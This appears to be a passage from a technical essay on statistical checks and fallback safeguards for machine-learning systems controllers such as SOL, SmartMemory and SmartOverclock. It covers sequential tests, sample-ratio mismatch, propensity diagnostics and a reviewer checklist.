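Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give a test that remains valid however often someone checks it. It keeps a running ratio, or odds, of how well two explanations fit the counts. For two actions that the controller chooses at random with equal probability, one explanation is that each rejection is equally likely to come from either action. The other is that the split has some unknown value, with all values equally likely beforehand. After a rejections under one action and b under the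 other, the odds in favour of an unequal split are

2^(a+b) × a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!.

If the true rates are equal, these odds have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and at most a 0.05% chance of ever reaching 2,000. For 20 and 60 rejections, the odds are about 4,200, so the monitor would raise an alarm at either threshold. The evidence is weaker than in the single test, about 1 in 4,200 instead of 1 in 200,000, because the guarantee also covers every earlier and later check.

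The formula uses only the rejections, so it works even if the overall rejection rate rises at busy hours, as long as it rises equally for both actions. This matters for a controller whose workload changes throughout the day. The method still assumes that the records are independent and that the probability of each action stays fixed.

Lindon and Malek report that a streaming company used a related test to compare a new version of its software with the old one. The new version had a bug that affected about 60% of devices, and the test detected the drop in successful video starts in less than a second.

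An engineer who monitors many contexts has to allow for the number of tests. With 100 combinations of action and context and a 5% threshold, about five will raise a false alarm on a single check. A threshold of 0.05% reduces the expected number to 0.05, but contexts with few observations will then need more data before the test can detect a real problem.

### Sample-ratio mismatch

Companies that run online experiments have a similar check for missing records. If an A/B test assigns half its users to each version but the final data contains noticeably fewer users of one version, something has removed users unevenly. This imbalance is called sample-ratio mismatch. Fabijan, Gupchup and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, compare it to a fever because it is a symptom of many different faults.

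Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a case in which a filter caused such a mismatch. MSN compared an image carousel of 12 rotating cards with one of 16. The team expected the longer carousel to increase engagement, but the results showed a decrease, along with a warning that the numbers of users didn't match the planned split. Some people had used the longer carousel so much that a bot filter classified them as bots and removed them from the analysis. After the team fixed the problem, the results showed that the longer carousel had significantly increased engagement.

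The filter applied the same rule to both versions. The bias arose because the new version changed its most enthusiastic users' behaviour in a way that made the filter reject more of them. Microsoft found a mismatch in about 6% of its A/B tests, and LinkedIn once found one in about 10% of the tests it analysed on a selected subset of users.

The usual check is a chi-square test. It adds up

(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

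over the versions and raises an alarm if the total is too large to be chance. As *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) notes, the same statistic can test whether rates are equal across groups, so it extends the comparison of rejection rates to more than two actions. Microsoft sets its alarm at a probability of 0.05% and withholds the results of any test that fails.

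The sample-ratio check is much less sensitive than counting rejections directly. In the earlier example, the filter kept 980 records under A and 940 under B. With 960 expected for each, the chi-square total is 0.83, equivalent to a z-score of 0.9. The engineer would need 25 times as many records for the kept counts to give the same z-score as the rejection counts, 4.6. The check is therefore most useful for losses that leave no entry in the rejection log, such as readings that a driver never returns.

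An A/B test usually has a fixed split, but a learning controller changes its probabilities from record to record. London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, adapt the check to this case. For each action, they add up 1/p over the records with that action, where p is the probability logged for it in that record, and divide by the total number of records. If the log is sound, the result should be close to 1.

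Suppose the controller logs probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for leaving 3, 5 and 10 cores. In a quarter of windows, a safety layer blocks the choice of 3 cores and the controller draws again from the other two. The true probability of leaving 3 cores is then 0.15, so its check gives 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. The checks for 5 and 10 cores both give about 1.06, so the low value identifies 3 cores as the blocked action.

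The engineer should run the check separately for each action because errors for different actions can cancel in an average. In an example by London and Joachims, the logged probabilities of three actions are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, but the true ones are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The separate checks give 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which average to 1, so the average would not reveal the errors. In tests on artificial data, the separate checks were more sensitive but raised more false alarms as the number of actions grew.

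Passing these checks doesn't prove that the data is unbiased. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that they miss a hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose half of all windows are busy, with a mean need of 5.0 cores, and the rest are quiet, with a mean of 2.6. An operator leaves all 10 cores in 80% of busy windows and 20% of quiet ones, but the log doesn't record which windows were busy. Counting the actions gives an estimated probability of 0.5 for leaving 10 cores, and the data passes the check with a value of exactly 1. But the windows with 10 cores have a mean need of 4.52, above the true mean of 3.8. Choosing some actions at random prevents this bias, as the test signal did for the heater.

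When a check fails, Microsoft asks whether the mismatch is confined to certain groups of users, whether the rule for including users caused it, and whether it was present from the start. A controller's engineer can count the records after each stage of the filter to find where the ratio first goes wrong, then look for affected contexts and for software changes made when the mismatch began.

### SmartMemory's random sample

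A count of rejected observations leaves out anything the controller never measured. SmartMemory, the controller that decides which parts of a customer's memory to keep in fast storage, divides memory into 2-megabyte batches and learns how often to scan each one, from once every 0.3 seconds to once every 9.6 seconds. Frequent scanning can slow the customer's work, but scanning less often misses accesses, because each scan counts at most one per page. Over 9.6 seconds, a page in constant use produces 32 hits at the fastest rate and one at the slowest. The main risk is that SmartMemory scans a busy batch too rarely and classifies it as little used.

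To detect this, SmartMemory scans a random 10% of batches at the maximum rate and treats the result as ground truth. It then estimates the share of accesses that the model's chosen rates would have missed, and raises an alarm if that share exceeds 25%. For example, if the fast scans find 1,000 accesses and the model's rates would have found 700, the model is missing 30%. The batches have to be random because a sample of only those classified as busy would leave out busy batches that the model has wrongly classified as quiet. Even the fast scans can't count more than one access per page in 0.3 seconds.

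SmartMemory normally keeps in fast memory the smallest set of batches that accounts for 80% of accesses. After an alarm, it stops using the model's classification and switches to a cautious default mode. In this mode, it reduces all the scans to the slowest rate so that the counts are comparable, then keeps the busiest 95% of batches in fast memory. A separate safeguard reads hardware counters that record accesses to slow memory directly. If those accesses exceed 20% of the total, it moves the 100 busiest batches in slow memory back to fast memory, or as many as will fit.

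Wang and colleagues tested these safeguards on a workload designed to be hard to learn. It alternated between 150 seconds of a Java benchmark and 80 seconds of sleep. The target was for at least 80% of accesses to go to fast memory. SmartMemory met the target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% of the time with all of them.

On its own, the hardware-counter safeguard immediately corrected two brief violations. But when the model was inaccurate for several learning periods in a row, that safeguard took minutes to restore the target. The random-sample check prevented the violation by withholding the bad predictions. These results come from a single difficult workload, so they don't predict performance in ordinary use.

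### What the controller does when the model fails

All controllers built on SOL check the model and the results separately. While the model check is failing, SOL replaces each prediction with a default but lets the model keep learning, so the model can recover without human help.

Recovery also requires data about actions other than the default. SmartOverclock's model check compares the reward the controller gets from faster clock speeds with the expected reward at the normal 1.5 gigahertz. If the average difference over the last ten seconds is too low, the controller uses 1.5 gigahertz instead of the model's choices. But it still tries random frequencies, so the model keeps receiving data from the faster speeds.

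A model check should also cover records that the filter keeps out of training. SmartHarvest's check measures how often its predictions leave the customer without an idle core. Its validation rule discards the windows in which this happens, so a check that used only the training data would never detect the problem.

The end-to-end safeguard measures harm directly, without checking the model. In SmartOverclock, it checks how much of the processor's time goes to useful work and stops overclocking when the processor is mostly idle or stalled. In SmartHarvest, it stops lending when the customer's virtual cores wait too long for physical ones. SOL also checks the model because these measurements usually detect harm only after it has begun.

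Wang and colleagues tested SmartOverclock's model check by forcing the model to choose the highest frequency every time. On a workload limited by disk speed, which gains nothing from a faster processor, power use rose by 268% without the check and by 18% with it. On a busy storage server that always benefits from a faster processor, the broken model still gave good results. The fault would have seemed harmless if tested only on that server, so the tests should include a workload for which the model's likely mistakes are harmful.

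Predictions can also arrive late, so SOL runs the model and the part that acts in separate loops, and the controller can still act when the model stalls. To test this, Wang and colleagues stopped the model for 30 seconds just as a batch of work finished, the worst moment for a controller that had raised the clock speed. A version that waited for the next prediction kept overclocking an idle machine and used 36% more power. SOL's version waited at most 5 seconds before returning to the normal speed and used 3% more. In a similar test of SmartHarvest, a one-second stall during a rise in demand increased the customer's response time by up to 30% if the controller waited for the model.

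Each SOL controller has a clean-up function that operators can call as a last resort, even if the controller has crashed or stopped responding. It stops the controller and restores the server to a safe state, for instance by returning every borrowed core. Operators can call it repeatedly without harm and without knowing how the controller works.

These experiments are good evidence that the fallbacks limit damage from faults their designers anticipated. But all the experiments ran on a single server, and the broken model was wrong in an obvious way. A model that was wrong only during one short phase of work might pass a check that averages over ten seconds.

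### A checklist for a reviewer

A reviewer who has to approve a filter can ask for the following:

1. The rejection log, with the action, its probability and the context of each rejected record, or of a random sample.
2. Results from random faults, action-related faults and drift, for learners with and without the filter.
3. Scores from randomly chosen actions that the outlier filter didn't touch.
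4. Rejection rates by action within each context, from a test that stays valid when someone repeats it.
5. A comparison of kept and rejected outcomes, even if the rejection rates are equal.
6. Proof that the controller continues to explore and learn while it uses default actions.
7. A measure of harm that doesn't depend on the model or the filter, and the level at which it stops the controller.
8. A demonstration that an operator can shut the controller down during a fault and restore the system.
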